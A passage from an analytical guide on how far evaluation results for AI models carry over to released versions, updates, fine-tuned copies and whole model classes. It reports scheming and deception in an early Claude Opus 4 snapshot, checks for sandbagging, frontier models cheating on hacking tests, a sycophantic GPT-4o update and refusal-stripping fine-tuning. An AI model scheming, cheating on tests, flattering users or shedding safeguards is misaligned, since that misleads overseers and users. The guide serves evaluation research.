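OpenAI stated that it did no "net-new training designed to advance cyber capabilities" between the tested checkpoints and the launch. This is more informative than the o1 wording because it identifies the kind of training that would have mattered most. But it doesn't rule out training designed to improve ordinary programming or persistence on long tasks, which could also make a model better at hacking. OpenAI says clearly that all the cyber results come from the representative checkpoints, but its heading for the cyber range results (from a set of simulated network attacks) uses the launched model's name, "GPT-5.6 Sol (August)".

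The self-improvement conclusion has the least support. Sol's general similarity to its July version, which was below the High threshold, is a reason to expect the same result, especially if the July version was well below it. But OpenAI gave no scores for the "intelligence evaluations" in that passage and did not say how large a difference would still count as similar. Suitable wording would be: "OpenAI did not test the August versions for self-improvement and expects them to remain below High, because Sol performed similarly to its July version on general tests."

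### METR's access log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025 and published a log of its access.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 5 November | METR gains access to that checkpoint's reasoning traces and sends OpenAI questions about its training |
| 7 November | METR receives another checkpoint |
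| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 November | METR learns that the checkpoint of 7 November is the final one |
| 12 November | METR learns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and its results, and that it should ideally repeat the tests |
| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

METR had been testing the final checkpoint for four days before it was told that the checkpoint was final. A day later, it learned that a bug might have made the results wrong. It is unclear from the log whether the bug was in the weights or in the software that served them. If it was in the software, METR would have tested the right weights and still got misleading scores. A matching hash therefore needs to be accompanied by a statement that the endpoint was serving the model properly.

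METR handled the notice of 12 November well by reporting that it collected its results after that notice, unless the text clearly refers to an early checkpoint. Readers can therefore apply the headline estimate, a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), to the final checkpoint. Applying it to the model OpenAI released also means relying on what OpenAI told METR.

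Configuration faults also turn up after publication. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, on 22 September, 19 days after the card was published, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. An evaluator can ask the developer in advance to report such faults, and should record each report, the affected results and any tests it repeated.

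METR did not repeat all its work on the final checkpoint, and some of it didn't need repeating. Its staff had read many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint to check whether broken tasks were lowering the score. They identified seven problematic tasks, and excluding those raised the final checkpoint's time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. If a task assumes a tool that the agent lacks, it is broken for every checkpoint, so that finding also applies to the final one. An explanation of why the earlier checkpoint failed a fair task would not carry over in the same way, because the final one might fail for a different reason.

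### When results from two checkpoints can be pooled

METR also tested the model on two software projects that METR estimates would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The final checkpoint made two attempts at each project, and the early checkpoint made three. METR reported that the model "failed all five attempts at each task".

After *n* failures in *n* independent attempts, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For the final checkpoint's two failures on one project, that is 78%, which rules out very little. Pooling all five failures from both checkpoints lowers it to 45%, but this assumes that both checkpoints had the same chance of success.

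If the early checkpoint was weaker, its failures are less informative about the final one. Suppose the final checkpoint's success rate is *p* and the early one's was half that. The chance of five failures is then (1 − *p*/2)³ × (1 − *p*)², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 61%. If the early checkpoint could not do the project, its three failures provide no information about the final one, and the limit goes back to 78%. If the early checkpoint was stronger than the final one, the 45% limit is cautious.

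Pooling failures to rule out a capability is sound when the evaluator ran both checkpoints in the same setup and has reason to think the earlier one was at least as capable as the final one, or nearly so. The evaluator can't get that reason from the results here, because two failures by the final checkpoint and three by the earlier one are compatible with very different success rates. Pooling successes requires more care. If the earlier checkpoint had completed a project once, "GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded in one of five attempts" would be misleading, because the final checkpoint would have succeeded in neither of its two.

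METR gave the number of runs for each checkpoint, so readers can separate them again. It used the two projects only as a rough check on its main estimate. On one project, METR saw a partial success by "GPT-5.1-Codex-Max" that went notably further than GPT-5 had, but it does not say which checkpoint produced it.

Pooling is harder to justify for propensities, which post-training can change quickly. METR looked for signs of sandbagging in 81 transcripts from two checkpoints. Of these, 31 came from a test of AI research skills, 11 from an early checkpoint and 20 from the later one. METR found no sandbagging in those 31. If each transcript is an independent observation, the 31 put the upper limit on the sandbagging rate at 9%, while the 20 from the later checkpoint alone put it at 14%. To estimate how the released model behaves, the evaluator should use the 14% limit. METR drew no confident conclusions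 from so small a sample.

Another way to combine checkpoints is to take the highest score. OpenAI did this on a protein test for Astra, where the main model scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. On a test about which bat coronaviruses can enter mammalian cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the main model 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. The highest score is the cautious choice for a rule-out claim, because if it is below the threshold, so is every other tested version's score. It is biased upwards as an estimate of what the released model does.

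### Models that changed between the test and the release

In December 2024, OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation to test a model that the foundation now calls o3-preview. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the foundation tested that version too.

| Version | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | Low compute | 76% |
| o3-preview | High compute | 88% |
| Released o3 | Low reasoning | 41% |
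| Released o3 | Medium reasoning | 53% |

The medium run returned only 93 of 100 answers, and the foundation marked the missing seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, well below either result for the preview.

OpenAI confirmed that the two models were different. The released o3 could process images, had less computing available for each answer, and had been trained further for chat and other products. OpenAI also stated that o3-preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but that it had not directly trained the released model on these puzzles. "o3 scores 76% on ARC-AGI-1" was a natural summary in December, but it was false for the o3 that people could use in April. The comparison can't show how much of the drop each change caused, and "low" meant different amounts of computing for the two models.

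Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick existed at the same time. In its April 2025 launch announcement, Meta cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' choices between two anonymous answers. Meta achieved the score with an "experimental chat version", but developers who downloaded Maverick received different weights. LMArena later objected that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the tested model to suit human preferences. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena added it. Meta had labelled the tested version "experimental", but a reader could easily have thought the word described Maverick in general. The wording "A chat variant that we have not released scored 1417" would have prevented this misreading.

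A third case concerns propensity. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It found so much scheming and strategic deception that it advised against deploying that snapshot, even inside the company. Anthropic printed this advice in the system card for the released model and acknowledged that Apollo's tests had not been repeated on the final version to confirm the findings. Based on its own tests of similar scenarios, Anthropic believed that the released model had improved substantially and was comparable to other models in its tendency to scheme and deceive.

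Apollo's advice therefore supports a strong claim about the snapshot but almost no claim about the Opus 4 that customers received. Findings like this are especially likely to go out of date, because a developer who learns of a bad tendency before release has a strong reason to train it away. It would be just as wrong to cite Apollo as having cleared the released model, since the claim that the tendency had shrunk came from Anthropic.

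OpenAI's printed transcripts from Apollo's earlier work on o1 label the model "o1-redteam", which is not one of the two names in OpenAI's list of checkpoints. The label suggests the near-final version used for external red teaming, but readers shouldn't have to infer that.

### Testing whether two versions are equivalent

When a developer re-runs some tests on the released model, it has to decide whether the scores are close enough to the checkpoint's for the results of the other tests to carry over. Many reports treat the versions as comparable if they find no statistically significant difference. In the card for the August update, OpenAI defines "comparably" as "no statistically significant difference".

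A small test can easily miss a real difference, so under this reasoning a weaker test makes it easier to call two results comparable. On OpenAI's extremism prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable answers 90.6% of the time and the previous ChatGPT model 94.3%, which OpenAI counted as comparable. The published scores are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests a test of 53 prompts. If that is right, and the two sets of answers are independent, a 90% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 5. The data are compatible with no change, but also with a change large enough that most readers would want to know about it.

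An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by presuming that the versions differ. Before testing, the evaluator sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would leave the conclusion unchanged. The versions count as equivalent only if the data rule out any larger difference.

Suppose Tamarack's developer gives the May checkpoint and the June release the same *n* items. Let *b* be the number of items that only the May checkpoint solves and *c* the number that only the June release solves. The estimated difference is *d* = (*c* − *b*)/*n*, and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²/*n*)/*n*. A 90% interval is *d* plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 percentage points, the developer has shown equivalence within a margin of 5 points. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests because it checks each limit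 separately at the 5% level.

| Items | Solved only by old | Solved only by new | Difference | 90% interval | Significant difference at 5%? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15 | 19 | 2 points | −2.8 to 6.8 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 75 | 95 | 2 points | −0.1 to 4.1 | No | Shown |
| 2,000 | 150 | 190 | 2 points | 0.5 to 3.5 | Yes | Shown |

The observed difference is the same in every row. With 200 items, the developer finds no significant difference but can't exclude a gain of more than 6 points. With 1,000, it still finds no significant difference but can exclude a gain or loss of 5 points or more. With 2,000, the difference is significant but too small to matter. Similarly, OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 reports that a simulation predicted a significant rise in disallowed sexual content compared with GPT-5.5, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses.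 OpenAI concluded that this did not materially change the overall risk.

A rule-out claim needs only the upper limit of the 90% interval. If the May checkpoint was too weak to be dangerous, a weaker release is no cause for concern, so the developer only has to exclude a meaningful gain, which the upper limit does at the 5% level. In the 200-item example the upper limit is 6.8, so the rule-out does not carry over. Suppose instead that the old checkpoint alone solves 25 of the 200 items and the new one alone solves 9. The interval is then about −12.7 to −3.3, and the rule-out carries over even though the versions are clearly not equivalent. For a rule-in claim only the lower limit matters, so the original 200-item result, with a lower limit of −2.8, would be good enough. Repeating the successful task on the release would usually support a rule-in more directly.

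The margin should depend on how close the original result came to the threshold. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 25 points below the threshold on the protein-binding test, so a 10-point gain would still have left it below. On a test about repairing laboratory protocols, it scored 44% against a threshold of 54%. That test has only 108 questions, so sampling error could account for nearly 8 points of the 10-point gap, and a margin of 5 points would be too large.

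Many dangerous-capability tests are too small to show equivalence within a 5-point margin. In the 200-item example, the two versions disagreed on 17% of items. At that rate, a developer would need about 580 items for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if the versions were identical in skill. OpenAI's two tests of hands-on laboratory knowledge have 60 and 156 questions. On either test, the interval would extend beyond 5 points on both sides even if the observed difference were zero. Running each item several times helps, because some of the disagreement is chance variation that would also appear between two runs of the same weights.

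The two versions also need to be tested on the same questions and scored the same way. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports 55.8% for Astra on a virology test, while SecureBio's figure for a pre-release checkpoint is 57.8%. SecureBio left out the questions that the model refused, whereas OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers. OpenAI also reports 63.1% with refusals counted as right, which implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions. Leaving those out would put Astra at about 60%, ahead of the checkpoint, provided that both organisations used the same question set.

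## When a result stops applying to later and modified versions

Suppose Tamarack's evaluator repeats the tests on the June release and publishes the results on 12 June. By December, the developer may have changed the weights without changing the name, or replaced Tamarack 3 with 3.1, and customers may have fine-tuned their own copies. The results are still correct for the June weights, but fewer readers may be using those weights. A report should therefore state which events would make its findings stop applying, and when readers should stop relying on them even if none of those events occurs.

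A rule-out claim needs an expiry date as well as a list of events that would void it, because people find better ways to use a model even when its weights haven't changed. A rule-in claim holds as long as the weights stay the same.

### Silent updates under the same name

A product name usually refers to whatever weights the developer currently serves. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If an evaluator had measured in mid-April how often "GPT-4o" flattered ChatGPT users, the finding would have stopped applying on 25 April and applied again after the withdrawal, even though the name stayed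 the same.

A model's answers can also change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces complaints about Claude to faults in the software and servers that delivered it. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context length. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests in early August and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. A test run during that hour would have measured a mixture of two configurations. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had not picked up the decline users were reporting.

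*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of drift, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of coding answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this to mean that GPT-4 had lost ability.

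Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Every number in the primality test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version tended to call every number prime and the June version tended to call every number composite, so the score collapsed because the model's habit of guessing had changed. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the answer from running when pasted directly, even if the code was correct.

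Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still found a fall from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to work step by step when asked. This is again a change in behaviour, and a different prompt might have reversed it. The study supports the claim that the June version answered differently with these prompts. To claim a loss of capability, the researchers would have had to try and fail to elicit the old performance from the June version.

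More recent work has focused on detecting changes cheaply. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and some developers let users see these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and checks whether its average probability has changed. The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at roughly a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It can't show whether a change matters, and it doesn't work where the developer hides the probabilities.

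An evaluator without access to probabilities can re-run a fixed set of prompts at intervals, but the set has to be large enough to detect a change. Suppose Tamarack 3 refuses 90% of harmful prompts in June and a silent update lowers this to 80%. With 100 independent prompts in each run, a one-sided comparison at the 5% level would detect the fall about 63% of the time, and with 300 prompts about 96% of the time. Weekly checks at that level would also raise two or three false alarms in an average year, so after an alarm the evaluator should run a larger test before withdrawing the finding.

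If the developer offers a dated identifier and promises not to change the weights behind it, the evaluator should test that version and name it. Otherwise the finding covers only the test dates, as in "Tamarack 3, as the developer served it from 3 to 9 June".

### When an announced update requires new tests

When a developer announces an update, readers at least know that the old results may not apply. Whether anyone repeats the tests depends mostly on the developer's policy, within loose legal limits.

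Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. Each report covers every model on public release as of a stated date, no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that a model used only internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of that model.

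The capability test would miss a public update that was no more capable but refused fewer dangerous requests. The policy would not require a separate analysis of that update, so the change could go undiscussed until the next Risk Report unless Anthropic described it in a system card first.

Anthropic also used to rely on training compute. Its 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient training methods) and every three months. The tests were also supposed to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the dangerous level through a further sixfold scale-up. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. The tests in one domain had not been designed to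 establish the buffer, because Anthropic had no technique for predicting with confidence how much capability the additional compute would add.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, covers launches and updates where there is "a plausible chance" that the model will reach one of the policy's capability thresholds, unless an existing safeguards report already deals with the resulting risks. Examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, and significant changes in how it offers an existing model, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it. The policy also covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

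That last example is close to circular, because OpenAI has to run some tests before it can discover an unexpected increase. According to a footnote, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (stores at lower numerical precision) from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. In unclear cases, an internal group of OpenAI leaders decides. The policy dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the policy to reflect more capable models and the environments they work in.

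Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company fully assesses a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before the first external release. After each later post-training run, it compares the new checkpoint with the last fully assessed one on size, provenance, input and output types, and general benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if that increase could materially undermine the reasons for judging the risk acceptable. To assess the second condition, it may run shortened versions of its dangerous-capability tests.

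Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below the capability levels it considers dangerous, to flag a model that might reach one of those levels before the next full assessment. This limits how long a finding that a model is below a dangerous level applies, with a longer period for models further below the level.

### The European and Californian rules

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a developer runs lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. It must justify its choice of points, which it can define by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, or how much computing the model uses to answer. The developer does a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and again whenever it has reasonable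 grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. It may reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, says OpenAI will update its report on a model if, for example, post-training materially changes the model's capabilities, a new integration materially increases risk, or a serious incident occurs. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is due. It will consider an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

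The exception for planned releases is a weak reason to leave a report unchanged. Customers may keep using the old model after its successor is released, and the successor may be late. In 2026, OpenAI itself held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The phrase "similarly safe or safer" comes from an appendix to the Code that lets a developer rely on a reference model it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the developer must know of no difference that could foreseeably raise the risk. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer training Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the two smaller models, it has little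 further work to do on them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, similarly safe or safer models are also exempt from the duty to publish a summary of the report.

The benchmark condition is useful for updates because it requires developers to run tests. But a lightweight benchmark can miss a narrow skill, and "negligible" needs a numerical definition, such as an equivalence margin fixed in advance.

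California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The statute doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

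Google DeepMind's two-part test is one answer to that question. OpenAI's governance framework also serves as its SB 53 framework, but it does not use the phrase "substantially modified", and its rule on updating reports applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. Readers in California therefore can't tell from it exactly when a new GPT version would require a new transparency report.

### What each trigger misses

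| Trigger | Where it appears | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Anthropic's Risk Reports; OpenAI's six-monthly check | A harmful change soon after the last check |
| Training compute | Anthropic's 2023 policy; the definition of a frontier model in SB 53 | Cheap fine-tuning and better tools |
| Measured capability | Google DeepMind's comparison after post-training | Narrow skills outside the benchmarks; changes in propensity |
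| Developer's judgement | OpenAI's "plausible chance"; "substantially modified" in SB 53 | Whatever the developer has no reason to look for |

Training compute has become less reliable for judging whether an earlier result still applies, as training methods have changed. OpenAI observes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. An update can also make a model more dangerous without any training, for instance by giving it a web browser.

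When a capability gain triggers retesting, the result depends on which earlier version is the baseline. Suppose Tamarack's developer repeats its dangerous-capability tests whenever a general benchmark score rises by at least 5 points, and five successive updates each raise the score by 3. If the developer compares each version with the one before, it never repeats the tests, even though the model has gained 15 points. If it compares each version with the last one it fully tested, the second update triggers new tests because the gain has reached 6 points. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by using the last fully assessed checkpoint as the baseline. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not state what baseline applies to an "incremental update".

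The three companies' policies and the European and Californian rules all leave the first decision to the developer, which has the most information but also the most to lose from a delayed release. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes that company's framework because it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". An outside evaluator can reduce the problem by writing its own triggers into its report. Readers can then see that a finding has lapsed even if the developer sees no need for new tests.

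### Modifications by other people

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can change them, and the developer can't recall the copies. Findings about refusal are the easiest to invalidate this way. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, undid much of the refusal training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 US cents. That model was closed, but customers could fine-tune it through OpenAI's API. With open weights, the developer can't even screen fine-tuning requests. A finding that "the model refuses 98% of dangerous requests" is then true of the original weights but nearly useless for judging what people can do with them.

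Once a model's weights are published, a finding that it has a capability holds up better than a finding that it lacks one. A modified copy may lose the capability, but anyone who wants it can go back to the original weights. A finding that the model lacks a capability has to cover what a determined person could add by further training, so testing the weights as published isn't enough. OpenAI's policy accounts for this by matching the elicitation to the access that users will have, including "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

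EU law covers few of these modifications. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If training Tamarack took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a modification would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations for those duties to apply. Fine-tuning that removes refusals needs a tiny fraction of that.

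OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe "malicious fine-tuning", in which the developer modifies its own model as a capable attacker might after release. They first removed the model's refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. To make it more skilled in biology, they then gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. They also trained it in hacking, using security challenges in a setting where it could write and run code.

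The fine-tuned models scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its High threshold in both domains. Compared with other open-weight models of the time, gpt-oss increased biological capability slightly at most and did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI used these results in its case for releasing the weights.

OpenAI's fine-tuning study is much stronger evidence for a rule-out claim than a test of the published weights, because the company's staff had better training methods than most attackers, knew the model well and still failed to reach the threshold. But the result is only a lower bound on what fine-tuning can achieve. Someone could collect better training data, spend longer or combine the model with tools that did not exist in August 2025. The study covered only biology and hacking, so it can't support a claim about other dangers. It also compared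 the model with o3, so its conclusion depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High.

The two comparisons in the study age differently. As stronger open-weight models appear, it becomes safer to say that gpt-oss adds little to what attackers already have. The claim that nobody can bring gpt-oss up to the High threshold becomes less safe, because attackers' methods improve while the weights remain available. A report should keep the two apart. Suitable wording would be:

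In August 2025, OpenAI removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals and trained it for biology and hacking. The resulting models scored below o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold. We conclude that a skilled attacker using the methods available then would probably not have raised gpt-oss-120b to that threshold in either domain. Better data, training methods or tools could change this conclusion.

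The claim that "gpt-oss is safe to fine-tune" would go far beyond the study. Applying the result to the smaller gpt-oss-20b would also go far beyond it, unless the report explained why the larger model sets an upper limit for the smaller one.

### Writing the validity clause

A validity clause briefly states which version a finding covers, how long the finding applies, and what would make it lapse sooner. Developers already write something similar for their own use. Under its governance framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Publishing such conditions next to the finding would let readers check them.

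Each condition should be an event that someone can observe. Readers can check a condition such as "if its score on this public benchmark rises by more than 5 points from the June result", but "if the model becomes significantly more capable" depends on a judgement that nobody may make. The score should always be compared with that of the tested version, so that several small updates can together meet the condition. The expiry date for a rule-out claim is partly arbitrary, but six months matches the longest interval in Anthropic's policy and is easy to shorten for a result close to a threshold.

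The evaluator should also spell out what expiry means. A lapsed finding is untested for the current model and may well still be true. For Tamarack 3, suppose the evaluator found that the June release could write the web-server exploit but fell below the threshold on a test of breaking into a whole network. The clause might read:

> These findings concern Tamarack 3, version tamarack-3-2026-06-01, which we tested through the developer's API from 3 to 9 June 2026, with input and output filters off and a limit of 2 million tokens per task. They do not cover Tamarack 3.1, fine-tuned copies or copies on other companies' servers. The finding that this version can write the web-server exploit has no expiry date. The conclusion that it is below the network-intrusion threshold expires on 9 December 2026, or earlier if the developer changes the weights behind this identifier (announced or not), releases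 the weights, lets customers fine-tune them, or gives the model new tools or a higher token limit. It also expires early if anyone publishes a method that raises this version's score on our public practice tasks by more than 5 points above the June result. After the conclusion expires, readers should treat the question as untested. We will re-run 300 fixed prompts each month and publish any change that a larger test confirms.

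## Claims about a model family or class

The validity clause for Tamarack 3 covers one version of one model, but many readers want broader claims. A security team may ask whether frontier models can write exploits, and a government department may ask about every model that one developer sells. Any answer is a claim about a population, because the evaluator has tested some of the models and is describing the rest as well.

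In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the kind of evidence that claims about a model family or class are usually based on. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts how often models broke the rules of AISI's hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for each model.

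| Model | Developer | Share of 475 runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The 2,375 runs are plenty for a claim about these five models, but the sample size for a claim about frontier models in general is five. More runs would measure each tested model more precisely but would not provide evidence about untested models.

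### The five-of-five calculation

All five models attempted to cheat. If AISI had drawn them at random from a large population in which a share *q* of models would attempt to cheat in this test, the chance of all five doing so would be *q*⁵. That chance falls to 5% when *q* is 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%, which is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the share. The result is therefore compatible with a population in which more than four in ten models would complete the same test without attempting to cheat.

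| Models tested, all showing the property | Lower bound on the share in the population |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A single exception lowers the bound considerably. If four of the five models had cheated, it would be 34%.

The evaluator also has to define the property. "Attempted to cheat at least once in 475 runs" is easy to satisfy, since a model that attempts to cheat in only 0.5% of runs has a 91% chance of doing so at least once in 475. With so many runs per model, each model's rate is more informative than the fact that five out of five models met the definition.

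### Convenience samples and shared lineage

The 55% bound assumes random selection, which is rare in practice. Evaluators tend to test models they can access and their readers have heard of. AISI does not explain how it chose its five models, and all of them come from two developers. The results are therefore weak evidence about models from Google, xAI or any other company.

Models from the same developer also tend to resemble each other, because the developer reuses data, training methods and sometimes weights. In AISI's results, each OpenAI model cheated more often than either Anthropic model. At the extreme, if a developer's models always behaved alike, the five models would count as only two independent observations, and the lower bound would fall to 22%. Even that bound would be valid only if the developers had been chosen at random.

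Models from different companies can also share lineage. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This has not been proved, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If it were true, finding the same habit in all three models would be weaker evidence of a general pattern than finding it in three independently developed models. Counting Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two models would be the clearest case of double counting, since their weights are identical.

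### Four steps to a class claim

An evaluator who wants to say that frontier models can write the web-server exploit first needs to define the population precisely enough that someone else could list its members. "Frontier models" is too vague for that, so the evaluator could instead specify "models that any customer could use through an API on 30 June 2026 and that scored at least 70% on a named public benchmark". Suppose 12 models qualify.

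The evaluator then chooses models from the list and records how they were chosen. Ideally, the evaluator would number the 12 models and draw five at random. If a developer refuses access, the report should disclose the refusal, because a developer who expects bad results has more reason to refuse. Replacing that model with one that is easier to get, without telling the reader, would hide that the sample is less random.

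Third, the evaluator reports the result for each model. Suppose the five models succeed in 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1 of their 10 attempts. The pooled rate is 44%, but a reader who saw only that figure would not know that one model succeeded just once.

The general claim comes last. The bound is higher for a population of 12 than for a large one, because five models make up a substantial part of it. If only 7 of the 12 had the property, the chance of drawing five of those seven would be 21 in 792, or 2.7%. If 8 had it, the chance would be 7.1%. The evaluator can therefore write:

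> We drew five models at random from the 12 listed in the appendix. Each wrote the exploit at least once in ten attempts, and the number of successes ranged from one to nine. We are 95% confident that at least 8 of the 12 models have this capability in our test setup.

Testing all 12 models would remove the uncertainty that comes from sampling them. Testing every model is often realistic for frontier models, because few companies make them, and nearly always realistic for a single family. If Tamarack 3 comes in three sizes, the evaluator should test all three or name the ones it tested.

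### One set of weights or a training recipe

Some claims are about a training recipe, meaning the data, architecture and methods that produced a model. "Tamarack 3 refuses dangerous requests" is about one set of weights, while "This developer's safety training makes models refuse dangerous requests" is about a recipe, and Tamarack 3 is only one sample of what that recipe produces. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so running the same recipe with a different seed, the number that fixes this randomness, produces a different model.

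Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguished a model "artifact" from the "procedure" that created it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. On a test of identifying whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy was fairly steady at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. But a measure of gender bias, the correlation between the model's choices and the actual gender balance of each occupation, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A later training step caused some of that spread, but much of it came from those pre-training differences. Someone who tested a single copy could therefore have correctly reported strong bias or almost none for that copy.

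Sellam and colleagues also showed how to account for the choice of seeds and test items together, by repeatedly redrawing both from the available data and measuring how much the result varies. When they compared two ways of reducing gender bias, redrawing only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which looks like strong evidence of a difference. Redrawing only the test items gave 0.053, and redrawing both gave 0.132, which is weak evidence.

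*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, with only two outlier runs, both at the largest size. But runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

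It is unclear how far this applies to frontier models, which are vastly larger. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models never did. This suggests that larger models vary less across seeds. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and some of these differences remained when the data order was fixed.

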